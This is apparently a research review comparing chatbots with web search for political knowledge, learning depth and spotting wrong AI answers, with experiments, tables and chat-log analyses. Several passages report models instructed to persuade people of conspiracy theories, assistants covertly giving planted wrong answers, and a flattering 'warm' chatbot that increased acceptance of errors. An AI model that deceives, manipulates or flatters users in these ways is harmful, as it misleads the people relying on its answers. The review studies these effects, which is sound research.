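Experiments have found no sign that chatbots do worse than search engines on political questions. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested UK residents on climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The comparison between chatbots and search engines involved 1,147 people. The total of 2,858 often cited for the study combines two experiments.

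Participants rated how much they agreed with 16 statements on four topics, half true and half false. They then researched two of the topics with either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and rated the statements again. The topics they hadn't researched served as a comparison, in case their answers changed simply because they had seen the statements before.

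Researching the topics increased people's belief in the true statements and reduced their belief in the false ones, by nearly the same amount with either tool. Chatbot users spent an average of 17.9 minutes on their two topics, and search users spent 19.8 minutes.

The phrase "as effectively as" in the title is a little stronger than the evidence supports. On the statistical model's scale, research had an effect of 0.26, and the estimated difference between the tools was only 0.02. But the plausible range for that difference ran from −0.09 to 0.13. At one end of that range, chatbot users would have gained about 30% less from their research than search users, and at the other, about two thirds more.

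The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. The plausible range covered this whole band, which they took as support for equality. To establish equality, the range would have to fit inside the band, and it doesn't. The best estimate is close to zero, but there could still be a real difference in either direction.

The other 1,711 people all used GPT-4o. Some had the ordinary version, while others had one that the researchers had instructed to be persuasive or to support the user's existing views. Luettgau and colleagues found no difference between these groups in how much people's beliefs changed. This is reassuring, but each person had only a short session on well-documented issues. The chatbots in both experiments had no web search, so the trial doesn't show how they would handle breaking news.

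Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, reached a similar conclusion in two nationally representative US experiments, one on crime rates and the other on vaccine safety. They randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google or no help. The ChatGPT users learned more than people without help, but not substantively more than the Google users. They did show better comprehension of what they had researched, which is different from learning the right facts.

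### What a result of "no difference" can mean

Agreement among the experiments is strongest on time. People using a chatbot saved 6% to 10% of their time when they researched political topics and about half when they compared cars. The exception is the live-events experiment, which compared a chatbot with filters rather than a search engine. Agreement on accuracy is weaker, because a chatbot and the alternative can be equally accurate for several different reasons.

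One limitation is small sample size. With about 48 people in each group, as in the 2023 experiment, and a question that half of them get right, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 20 percentage points, and a real difference of 10 points would often go unnoticed. In the Australian result for the helpline number, the plausible range ran from a 33-point disadvantage for Copilot to a 3-point advantage, so it does not show that the tools are equally good.

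The choice of questions also affects which tool does better. When nearly everyone gets a question right, as with the flight websites and the easy SUVs, even a much better tool can barely score higher. Adding questions that the chatbot tends to get wrong can turn its lead into a tie or a loss. If the SUV results are taken at face value, the chatbot's small lead on easy pairs would disappear once about 6% of the pairs were like the 4Runner. With one such pair in five, as in the experiment, chatbot users would be right about 86% of the time and search users about 92%.

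Users sometimes fail to act on a chatbot's correct suggestions. In the symptoms trial, a relevant condition appeared in about 69% of conversations but in at most 34.5% of final answers, so users kept roughly half of the relevant suggestions. If a newer model mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation but users still kept only half of them, they would be right about 50% of the time, hardly better than the estimated 47% for the controls. To do much better, the chatbot would also have to make its best suggestion stand out. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but thought it unclear whether users would benefit.

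The age of the models matters most where the chatbot made the mistake. A current assistant that looks up the 4Runner's measurements would probably get them right, and its users would choose the right car without having to catch an error. The 2023 results on fact-checking and difficult comparisons are therefore likely to be too pessimistic about today's chatbots, but they may still be a fair guide to how people behave when a chatbot gets something wrong.

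Search engines now often put an AI summary above the links. A new trial would therefore need a group with the summaries switched off to find out what people gain or lose by reading the pages themselves.

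## Experiments on how well people understand a topic afterwards

Someone can get a correct answer from a chatbot and still be unable to explain it the next day. This hardly matters for a helpline number, but it matters when people want to understand a subject, such as how to grow vegetables or why interest rates affect house prices. The largest body of evidence that chatbots are worse for this purpose comes from *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025). In seven experiments with 10,462 people, those who learned from a model's summary later wrote poorer advice than those who learned from web links. Two other comparisons found no such loss.

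### Writing advice for a friend

In the first experiment, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden, researched the topic with either Google or ChatGPT, and then wrote the advice. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that across the experiments, people who used model summaries spent less time learning, put less time and thought into writing, and felt they had learned fewer new things. Their advice was also shorter and more like everyone else's.

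According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing where it came from. They found the advice based on model summaries less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy than the advice based on web search, and were less willing to follow it.

*Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) attributes this to a lack of "friction". People who use links have to choose pages, read them and fit them together, and that work helps them learn. Suppose one page says to plant tomatoes in mid-May and another says to wait until after the last frost. The reader has to work out that the mid-May date is for one particular climate. A summary that says "plant after the last frost" is correct and quicker to read, but the reader doesn't have to work out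 how the two rules are connected. *Easy Come, Easy Go?* (Yang, Shin and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar trade-off between efficiency and depth of processing.

People who read AI summaries showed shallower knowledge than people who read linked websites, even when both groups received the same facts. Melumad and Yun tested this because a chatbot's answers might simply contain less to learn from, and Wright and colleagues did find less variety in models' answers than in Google's results. Melumad and Yun let 1,979 people type only one query and gave everyone the same facts whatever they typed, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In another experiment, everyone used Google to learn about healthier living, but some got the ordinary links and others got an AI Overview. Those who got the AI Overview also showed shallower knowledge.

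These controls make it unlikely that missing facts or the choice of company caused the whole difference, but they don't prove that friction did. People who read several websites may see the same fact worded in several ways, and that repetition could help them remember it even if they do no work to combine the sources. The most tightly controlled test of the friction explanation is also the least like normal use, because its one-query rule stopped people from asking the chatbot to explain something again, which is one of its main advantages for a learner.

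The advice is also an indirect measure of knowledge, because someone who has learned just as much but feels less involved may write less. Participants felt they had learned less, which supports the researchers' interpretation, but people are often poor judges of how much they have learned. In the Bing experiment by Liang and others, for example, participants felt they had done better with the chatbot when they hadn't.

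Melumad and Yun also tested a version of GPT that showed live web links alongside its answers, as most assistants with search now do. Melumad reports that its users still had shallower knowledge than people who used standard Google, and that once they had the summary, they weren't motivated to open the links.

### Other signs of a loss

Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, had already found a similar pattern among students, who used either ChatGPT or Google to research nanoparticles in sunscreen and then made a recommendation. The evidence on this topic is unsettled. Students who used ChatGPT reported less mental effort but gave weaker arguments for their recommendations.

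Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, followed people for longer and gave them a proper test. Participants learned about nutrition and meal planning for at least ten minutes a day over eight days. One group used ChatGPT, and the other used Google, adding "-ai" to each search to hide the AI Overviews. On the test, the ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 out of 17 points and the Google group averaged 12.86.

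That gap is weaker evidence than it looks. If the tools were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large in Google's favour about 7% of the time, or about 14% counting gaps in either direction, as researchers usually do. Only 14 of the 40 people in the ChatGPT group and 21 of the 40 in the Google group finished the study, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

The clearest difference was on a question about reading a nutrition label. Before the study, 64% of the ChatGPT group and 62% of the Google group answered it correctly. Afterwards, 57% and 95% did. Some ChatGPT users complained that they hadn't seen real labels to practise on, which suggests that part of the loss came from what the chatbot showed them, not from how little work they did. Participants' diaries also suggest this, since ChatGPT often offered a finished meal plan when someone wanted the principles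 behind one. But the diaries also fit the friction explanation. Google users described checking a fact against another source in 19% of their entries, compared with 3% for ChatGPT users.

*Learning and Engaging With AI* (Marois, Lavallée and colleagues, 2026) tested memory directly. Sixty people wrote short answers to 12 questions, such as what threatens sea turtles, using either the web or a chatbot running on the small model Phi-3. People with the chatbot could also check its answers on the web. About half an hour after the last question, everyone took a surprise memory test without help. The web group got 50.6% right and the chatbot group 43.3%, a difference that could be due to chance, although the chatbot group had reported less effort.

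Among the chatbot users, the 17 who checked something on the web at least once scored 51.2% on the memory test, compared with 29.8% for the 10 who never checked, as the friction explanation predicts. However, people chose whether to check, and those who did may have been more interested or more careful to begin with.

### Two studies that found no loss

In *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the loss extends to debated topics. They published their predictions in advance and expected chatbot users to do worse. Each of the 194 participants considered one statement, such as "Bottled water should be banned" or "Students should have to wear school uniforms". They listed arguments for and against it, researched it with either GPT-5 mini or a search engine built on Brave's results, then listed arguments again and explained their own view.

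Chatbot users came up with an average of 2.77 new arguments and search users with 2.58. On a four-point scale of critical reasoning, based on coherence and the range of perspectives, chatbot users scored 2.82 and search users 2.85. Neither difference was significant. The researchers changed the first measure after registering the study. They had planned to subtract the number of arguments listed before from the number listed after, but most people didn't repeat their earlier arguments, so the subtraction would have been meaningless. Counting new arguments was a sensible correction, and it doesn't seem to have been chosen to produce a preferred result, since the result went against their prediction.

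In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (Divekar, Guerra and colleagues, 2025), 20 university students used both ChatGPT and Google. Each student used one tool for up to ten minutes to learn how the internet works and the other for up to ten minutes to learn about the power grid, and wrote an essay before and after. Two science teachers, who didn't know which tool the students had used, marked the essays from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. Essays written after using ChatGPT scored 4.08 for accuracy, compared with 3.60 after using Google. The essays did not differ significantly in depth, breadth or any of the other qualities.

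The accuracy result could easily be due to chance. If the seven ratings were independent and there were no real differences, the chance that at least one would look significant is about 30%. A combined test of all seven fell just short of significance. The study found no sign of harm, but it is weak evidence that ChatGPT made the students more accurate.

Divekar and colleagues also offer an alternative to the friction explanation. Students wrote prompts about twice as long as their Google searches and asked for simpler wording or for more on a particular point. To ask for this, they had to notice what they didn't understand. Their effort may therefore shift from combining sources to finding gaps in their own knowledge.

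### Why the results differ

| Study | Topic | What people produced | Effort with the chatbot | Result with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melumad and Yun | Mostly practical | Advice for others | Less time | Worse |
| Stadler and colleagues | Unfamiliar and debated | A reasoned recommendation | Less mental effort | Worse |
| Mittal and colleagues | Practical | Answers to a knowledge test | Less browsing and checking | Worse on two questions, overall unclear |
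| Marois and colleagues | General knowledge | Answers from memory | Less effort | No clear difference |
| Yu and colleagues | Familiar and debated | Arguments and a short explanation | More time | No clear difference |
| Divekar and colleagues | How a technology works | An essay, with notes allowed | Similar time | No clear difference, except in accuracy |

Sample size accounts for some of the disagreement. Yu and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a moderate effect, of about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary from person to person). If the true loss were a fifth of a standard deviation, their study would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting it. Their results are compatible with chatbot users finding anywhere from 15% fewer new arguments than search users to 30% more. These results make a large loss on such topics unlikely, but a small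 one is still possible. The study of 20 students can rule out even less.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Advice for a friend can be as long or short as the writer likes, so it depends heavily on motivation. Asking people to list arguments prompts them to show what they know, which could hide a difference that would appear in freer writing. Divekar and colleagues let students use their notes, so the essays partly measured how good the notes were. Mittal and colleagues and Marois and colleagues tested knowledge or memory most directly. The results of both studies tended to favour search, but neither showed a clear overall difference.

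Whether summaries are bad for learning may depend more on how familiar the topic is than on whether it is practical or a matter of debate. Melumad and Yun do suggest that models are less useful for practical knowledge, and the trial by Luettgau and colleagues found similar gains in political knowledge with chatbots and search. But students who used ChatGPT to research nanoparticles in sunscreen, which are also a matter of debate, reasoned less well. Most people have heard the arguments about school uniforms before, so they had little to learn from either tool.

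Payment is a weaker explanation. Hedrih points out that Melumad and Yun paid participants regardless of the quality of their advice, so participants had little reason to work hard. But Yu and colleagues also paid a fixed amount, £3.39, and found no loss. Melumad and Yun's result also held when the topic was personally important to participants. The students in Divekar's study may have tried harder with both tools because a researcher was present.

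Restrictions on the tools don't explain the disagreement either. Divekar and colleagues suggest that their result may differ because they let students use the ordinary products, but according to Melumad, most of the seven experiments put no limits on searching or prompting. The one-query rule is therefore a problem only for the experiment that used it.

The best explanation is probably how much work people did. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, the summaries saved people time. In the study by Yu and colleagues, chatbot users spent almost eight minutes on their research and search users about five and a half. The friction explanation doesn't predict a loss when people put in as much effort with a chatbot as with a search engine, so the Yu study doesn't refute it. But time is only a rough guide to effort, and chatbot users may have spent some of the extra minutes reading long replies.

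### A study that could settle it

A better experiment would randomly assign people to use a set of links, a summary of the same facts, or that summary with a chatbot that answers follow-up questions. Everyone would have the same amount of time to learn about an unfamiliar topic, a practical skill for some and a debated question for others. Half would receive a fixed payment and half a bonus for doing well later. They would write advice straight afterwards, and a week later they would take a test that included a new problem, without using notes.

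If the people who read the summary wrote worse advice but did equally well on the test, they would have learned as much but been less motivated to write. If they did worse on the test even with a bonus and equal time, the friction explanation would be much more convincing. If asking follow-up questions closed the gap, the problem would be stopping after a single summary rather than learning from a chatbot.

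The researchers would need about 525 people per tool to have a 90% chance of detecting a loss of 0.2 standard deviations. To test whether the loss is 0.2 standard deviations larger for practical skills than for debates, they would need about 4,200 people for only two tools, which is less than half the number Melumad and Yun recruited.

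## Experiments on whether people catch a wrong AI answer

People who rely on a chatbot's answer instead of reading several pages need to notice when that answer is wrong. Researchers have measured how often people notice in experiments where the researchers knew or controlled which of the AI's answers were right. Participants accepted most of the wrong answers and rejected some of the right ones. Accepting a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself is called automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation.

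### Automation bias in the cockpit

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flight task. They followed a moving target with a joystick, reported when they passed certain points on a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students also had a computer that announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers told this group that the computer could make mistakes but the gauges were always accurate.

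According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the computer missed 41% of the events it failed to announce (errors of omission), while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the computer recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed its advice about 65% of the time (errors of commission).

Even so, the computer improved the average score. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, gives these results:

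| Events | With the computer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the computer handled correctly | 83.0 right | 71.9 right |
| 12 that it missed or got wrong | 5.6 right | 11.8 right |
| All 100 | 88.7 right | 83.7 right |

(The middle row is the difference between the other two.) If students treated a worse computer the same way, their advantage would disappear once it failed on about one event in five.

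Only one of the students avoided all six possible errors of commission, even though they underestimated the computer, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Professional pilots did no better in simulated flights that Aviation Today describes. Almost all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire. Afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough evidence.

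Skitka and colleagues suggested that the bias arises because people like to save effort, feel less responsible when they share a task, and may treat a computer as an authority. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) adds that people monitor a machine less well when other tasks compete for their attention. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 papers in 2012 and called the bias "fairly robust and generic" across fields, according to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*.

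Expertise helps people catch wrong AI answers, but even experts miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

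### What carries over to questions and answers

Accepting a false answer is an error of commission. An error of omission is closer to reading an answer about ibuprofen that leaves out water tablets and not thinking to ask about them. The experiments below cover only false answers, so they provide little evidence of how often people notice that something is missing.

The students in the flight simulator could look at a gauge they knew to be accurate, but someone who asks a chatbot about an obscure fact usually has no such reference. They can look for another source, but that takes time and the source may also be wrong. Accepting a wrong answer can therefore be reasonable. If a tool is right more often than you are and you can't check it, the best policy is to accept all its answers, even though some will be wrong.

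Divided attention may matter less, because a person asking a question isn't usually doing another demanding task at the same time, such as flying a plane. But chatbots' fluent, assured language could strengthen automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. In a related 2024 experiment by Anderl and others, as Yazan and colleagues summarise it, people found information more credible in a conversation than in static text such as a Wikipedia article, and were worse at spotting inaccuracies in the conversation.

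### Checking claims with ChatGPT or Wikipedia

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether 20 claims each were true. Half the claims were false, and all came from a collection that crowdworkers (people recruited online for small tasks) had written to fool readers. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The help people received depended on which of five groups of 16 they were in. ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, wrote its explanations from the same ten Wikipedia passages that some of the groups read.

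| What people saw with the claim | Right when ChatGPT was right | Right when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and a ChatGPT explanation that cited them | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people with ChatGPT's explanation were right 74% of the time and people with the passages 73%. The explanation group was also faster, taking one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help.

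The readers accepted about 65% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts and rejected about 13% of its right ones. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so someone who accepted every verdict would have scored about 78%, which is better than the group's 74%. The readers lost more accuracy by rejecting right verdicts than they gained by rejecting wrong ones.

On these figures, people score higher with explanations than with passages whenever the model is right more than about 70% of the time. If a newer model were right on 95% of such claims, people would score about 84% with its explanations and 78% with passages. This assumes that they would be just as good at spotting its mistakes, which is doubtful. When people caught ChatGPT's mistakes, it was most often because it had contradicted itself. For example, it called one claim about a judge's death and burial false while giving details that showed it was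 true. A better model probably makes fewer such obvious mistakes.

People who rejected correct verdicts mostly relied on their own knowledge or a guess. One participant thought they remembered something from a tour of Alcatraz and trusted that memory over a correct explanation.

Newer models can be convincing when they are wrong. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for the theory or against it. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially, with no consistent advantage for the truth, and people rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative. A later correction reversed that model's effect on beliefs. A model instructed to persuade is a harsher test than one that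 is wrong by accident, but the result gives little reason to think that people can tell from the conversation alone when a model is wrong.

### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Anyone can check this by adding up the prices, so these puzzles are more like the cockpit with its accurate gauges than like a question about an obscure fact.

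In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to the assistant got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those two figures average about 51%, which would make the assistant look mildly helpful.

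People opened the chat for only about half of the puzzles, so the figures understate its effect on those who used it. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people working alone (77 compared with 65 on a 100-point scale), although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from automation bias because they think people are giving up their own reasoning, not just making particular errors. The experiments don't really show that, because the data can't distinguish people who stopped thinking from people who thought about the puzzle and fell for the usual trap. People got 54% of the puzzles wrong working alone and about 69% wrong with a wrong assistant, so many of those who followed its tempting answer would have made the same mistake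 without it.

A second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit made them less accurate, but they accepted about as many of the assistant's wrong answers as people without a limit did (72% and 75%). Hurrying therefore seems to be a small part of the problem. People who trusted AI more or scored lower on a short intelligence test followed more wrong answers.

### When people are free to look elsewhere

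In a May 2026 study, Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot running on GPT-4.1 showed each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could ask it more questions, click a button for a web search or use any other tool. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

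Even with these tools available, a typical participant was right about 70% of the time when the chatbot was right and 23% of the time when it was wrong, based on the study's main statistical model. Guessing would have given 25%.

Whether people checked an answer depended far more on the person than on the answer. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for every question and 63 did so for none. Participants were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. Those who already trusted chatbots were much less likely to open other pages.

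Opening more web pages was not associated with higher accuracy. This may be because the researchers chose the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer to each question, so people who checked could easily find a page that agreed with it. For instance, Wikipedia ranked Venezuela's plant life above Colombia's, but the study counted Colombia as correct. Checking would probably help more with an error that the chatbot had made up.

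People also rejected correct answers. Participants who rated a question as about two points harder for the chatbot, on a seven-point scale, had nearly 80% lower odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was right, but about 2.5 times higher odds when it was wrong. They gave this rating after answering, so some may have rated a question as harder only because other pages disagreed with the chatbot.

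Half of the participants had a "warm" version of the chatbot, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. The estimated effect on right answers was almost the same size and only just missed statistical significance, so a friendly tone may make people agree more whether the answer is right or wrong. Yazan and colleagues instead treat the effect as a special danger of wrong answers. Warmth had no clear effect on how often participants were right.

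### What helps, and what it costs

If people were suspicious of every AI answer, they would catch more errors but also reject more correct answers. A useful remedy has to help them catch errors without making them reject too many correct ones.

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, showing people arguments for both sides raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims that ChatGPT had got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on those it had got right. With those figures, the trade-off raises overall accuracy only if the model is right less than about 60% of the time. One difficulty was that ChatGPT could produce a good argument for a false claim. For example, it supported the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins, when he ranked fifth, by repeating the claim as if it were in the evidence.

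**Citations** don't have this drawback, but they help less than one would hope. When people saw the passages together with an explanation that cited them, they still did well if ChatGPT was right. If it was wrong, they scored 43%, compared with 35% for the explanation alone. That gap could be due to chance, according to the paper's own test, although its introduction calls it a significant reduction in over-reliance. People did better on these claims with the passages alone, at 54%. Adding the explanation didn't save time either, since people took 2.7 minutes per claim when they had both the passages and the explanation.

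Citations can also reassure people who never open them. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Kim and others in which sources made people more confident and seemed to make the answers more credible. People who checked the sources got better at judging when to rely on the AI, though they still sometimes relied on it too much. But few people may check. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, the chatbots always supplied working links, yet these accounted for only 1% of participants' visits to ordinary web pages, or about 20 out of 2,000.

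**Stated uncertainty** has a less predictable effect. Kim and others also tested phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." in answers to medical questions, and found that people's reactions depended heavily on the exact wording. People with the AI checked other sources less often than people without it, and were less accurate overall. Warren and colleagues cite another experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones. The coloured warnings tested by Spatharioti and colleagues helped people choose the right car, but those warnings tended to appear where the errors were.

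Warren and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, then compared indicators in an experiment with 5,151 people. Some saw a confidence label or percentage beside a chatbot's answer, others saw information about its sources, and a comparison group saw neither. The answers were about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The indicators had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, and the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. The experiment measured only people's ratings, so it doesn't show whether an indicator would stop anyone from acting on a wrong answer.

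In interviews, the same researchers found that people disagree about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so they wouldn't need to. A percentage could therefore discourage checking even if it were well calibrated, meaning that answers marked 80% were right 80% of the time.

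Payment and feedback improved people's results both when the AI's answer was right and when it was wrong. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Assistant right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
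| Assistant wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People given payment and feedback rejected 42% of the wrong answers, compared with 20% for the others. That is the most encouraging result for any of these remedies, but the people in this group also became much better at solving puzzles alone. They therefore still did about 19 points worse with a wrong assistant than alone, compared with about 12 points worse for the other group. Each person solved only one puzzle alone, so the difference between 19 and 12 may be chance. The feedback would be hard to reproduce outside an experiment, because people seldom find out straight away that an answer was wrong.

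Another option is to ask a second chatbot, which Yazan and colleagues recommend. In their study, people who consulted more AI sources were more accurate, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more of them. Consulting more sources may therefore be a habit of skilled users rather than the cause of their better answers. Two chatbots may also rely on the same bad pages, as the earlier calculation of shared errors showed.

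### Whether search engines mislead people too

A search engine also makes recommendations by putting some pages first. People tend to click near the top, and a false page there can mislead them much as a false chatbot answer can. They may also favour results that confirm what they already believe.

Searching online can make people more likely to believe something false. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments, published by Aslett and others in 2024, in which people judged whether news articles were true. Those who searched online to check false or misleading articles were 18–22% more likely to rate them as true. People with weaker digital skills were especially likely to come across unreliable results. These findings are a reason for caution about advising people to check a chatbot's answer with a quick search.

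The comparisons between tools have been somewhat unfair to chatbots. Shaw and Nave planted errors in the assistant's answers, and Spatharioti and colleagues looked for a car that GPT-3.5 got wrong, but neither study planted or looked for errors in search results. Si and colleagues took all their passages from Wikipedia, which was also the source of the correct answers. On the open web, their readers would have seen advertisements, outdated pages and pages that repeated the false claim, and might well have scored less than 54% on the hard cases.

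A fairer experiment would show one group a false statement in a chatbot's reply and another group the same statement in the top search result. It would also include true statements, to see how many each group rejected. The search group would have an advantage if lower results contradicted the top one. But if those pages repeated the error, as pages often did in the Chinese study of yes-or-no questions, reading more of them would mainly make people more confident in the wrong answer.

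## What real use shows about who searches and who checks

Chat logs and browsing records are closer to ordinary use than experiments, in which researchers choose the questions and participants know that someone will mark their answers. These records show how often assistants look things up and how often people open a page to check, but not whether anyone ended up with the right answer.

### How often assistants look things up

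In the largest study of this kind, Amani and colleagues recruited people online to request copies of their chatbot histories, as EU data protection law allows, and donate them. 613 people donated 171,264 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, about 84% of them with ChatGPT.

ChatGPT searched the web to answer about 6% of messages, and Claude did so for about 3%. These figures cover people's whole chat histories, including earlier years, and the rate has since risen on all four platforms. ChatGPT searched more often when answering travel questions than health questions.

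People ask different assistants different things, so the logs can't show which model is most likely to search. To compare them, the researchers took 1,000 opening messages from the ChatGPT logs and sent them to one model from each company. Whenever a model searched, they sent it the same message again with search turned off. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the factuality of every answer from 1 to 5.

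| Model | Messages it searched for | Score with search | Same messages, search off | Messages it chose not to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |

The search rates of 14% for GPT and 83% for Claude are useful for comparing the models but not for predicting everyday use. Half of the messages came from conversations in which ChatGPT had searched, a far higher share than in the full logs. The researchers also used developer interfaces, where GPT-5.3-chat ran searches for only 140 of the messages, compared with 500 in the original ChatGPT conversations. The ChatGPT product may search more readily than the model does by itself.

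Developers give their models written instructions on when to search, which could explain why some models search more often than others. Amani and colleagues tested this by swapping leaked instructions between three OpenAI models. With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, o4-mini searched in response to 478 messages, down from 634. With o4-mini's instructions, GPT-5.3-chat searched in response to 169, up from 140. Most of the difference between these two therefore comes from the models themselves.

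### Whether models know what they know

Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at judging when they don't need to search, because their answers scored highest when they chose not to. The scores aren't quite enough to show this, since searching might have improved those answers too, and nobody tried it.

A better test compares only answers from memory. GPT scored 3.97 from memory on the messages it chose not to search for, and 2.81 on the others when it had to answer without search. The gap for the other three models was between 0.95 and 1.35 points. So all four tended to search where their memory was weaker.

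Deciding when to search may require less self-knowledge than it seems to. A message that asks for today's price or a link to a shop obviously needs a search. The need is harder to spot when a question looks easy, such as one about a fee that has changed without the user knowing. Average scores can't show how well the models handled those questions.

The models also have very different thresholds for searching. When I combine the searched and unsearched messages, GPT's average is 3.90 and Grok's is 3.95, although Grok searched more than five times as often.

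 Claude searched for most messages, and its factuality score was slightly lower with search (3.29) than without (3.41), though its answers became more complete.

That small drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could come from a quirk of the automated marking. To check the automated judge, three people marked 30 of the answers. On factuality, the judge came within one point of their middle score only 67% of the time, while the people came within one point of each other 83–87% of the time. Random errors largely cancel out over 825 messages, but a consistent bias would not. For example, if searched answers contain more specific claims, a strict judge would find more to mark down. Such a bias is less likely to explain the gains of 0.5 to 0.7 points for the other three models. Comparisons between companies are less reliable, because an OpenAI model did the marking.

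### What a user could check

The logs show whether a reply's links could be used to check its claims, but not whether anyone opened them. Missing links were a bigger problem than invented ones, which made up only 1–2% of the total. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims rested on pages that the assistant had retrieved but not cited, so a user couldn't have confirmed those claims even by opening every link.

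In ChatGPT's replies, claims that no retrieved page supported had an average factuality score of 2.84, compared with 3.47 for claims that the nearest citation supported. This is another reason to check the link when a claim matters.

### What happens when Google hides its summaries

Browsing records show how often people click. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,065 people in the United States, who had a Chrome extension installed for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 of them, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual.

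Overviews appeared, or would have appeared, on about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the Overview made an average of 0.38 clicks to other websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't, so Overviews cut clicks by 38%. People clicked on no other website in 72% of these searches with the Overview and 54% without it. The two groups behaved alike on searches that didn't trigger an Overview, which is good evidence that Overviews caused the difference. In a later version of the paper, the fall in clicks is 39.8%, according to Agarwal and Sen.

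Almost all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page. The top result lost the most clicks, falling from 0.23 per search to 0.12. This matters for accuracy because Xu and colleagues found that the top result was slightly more credible than the summary's sources.

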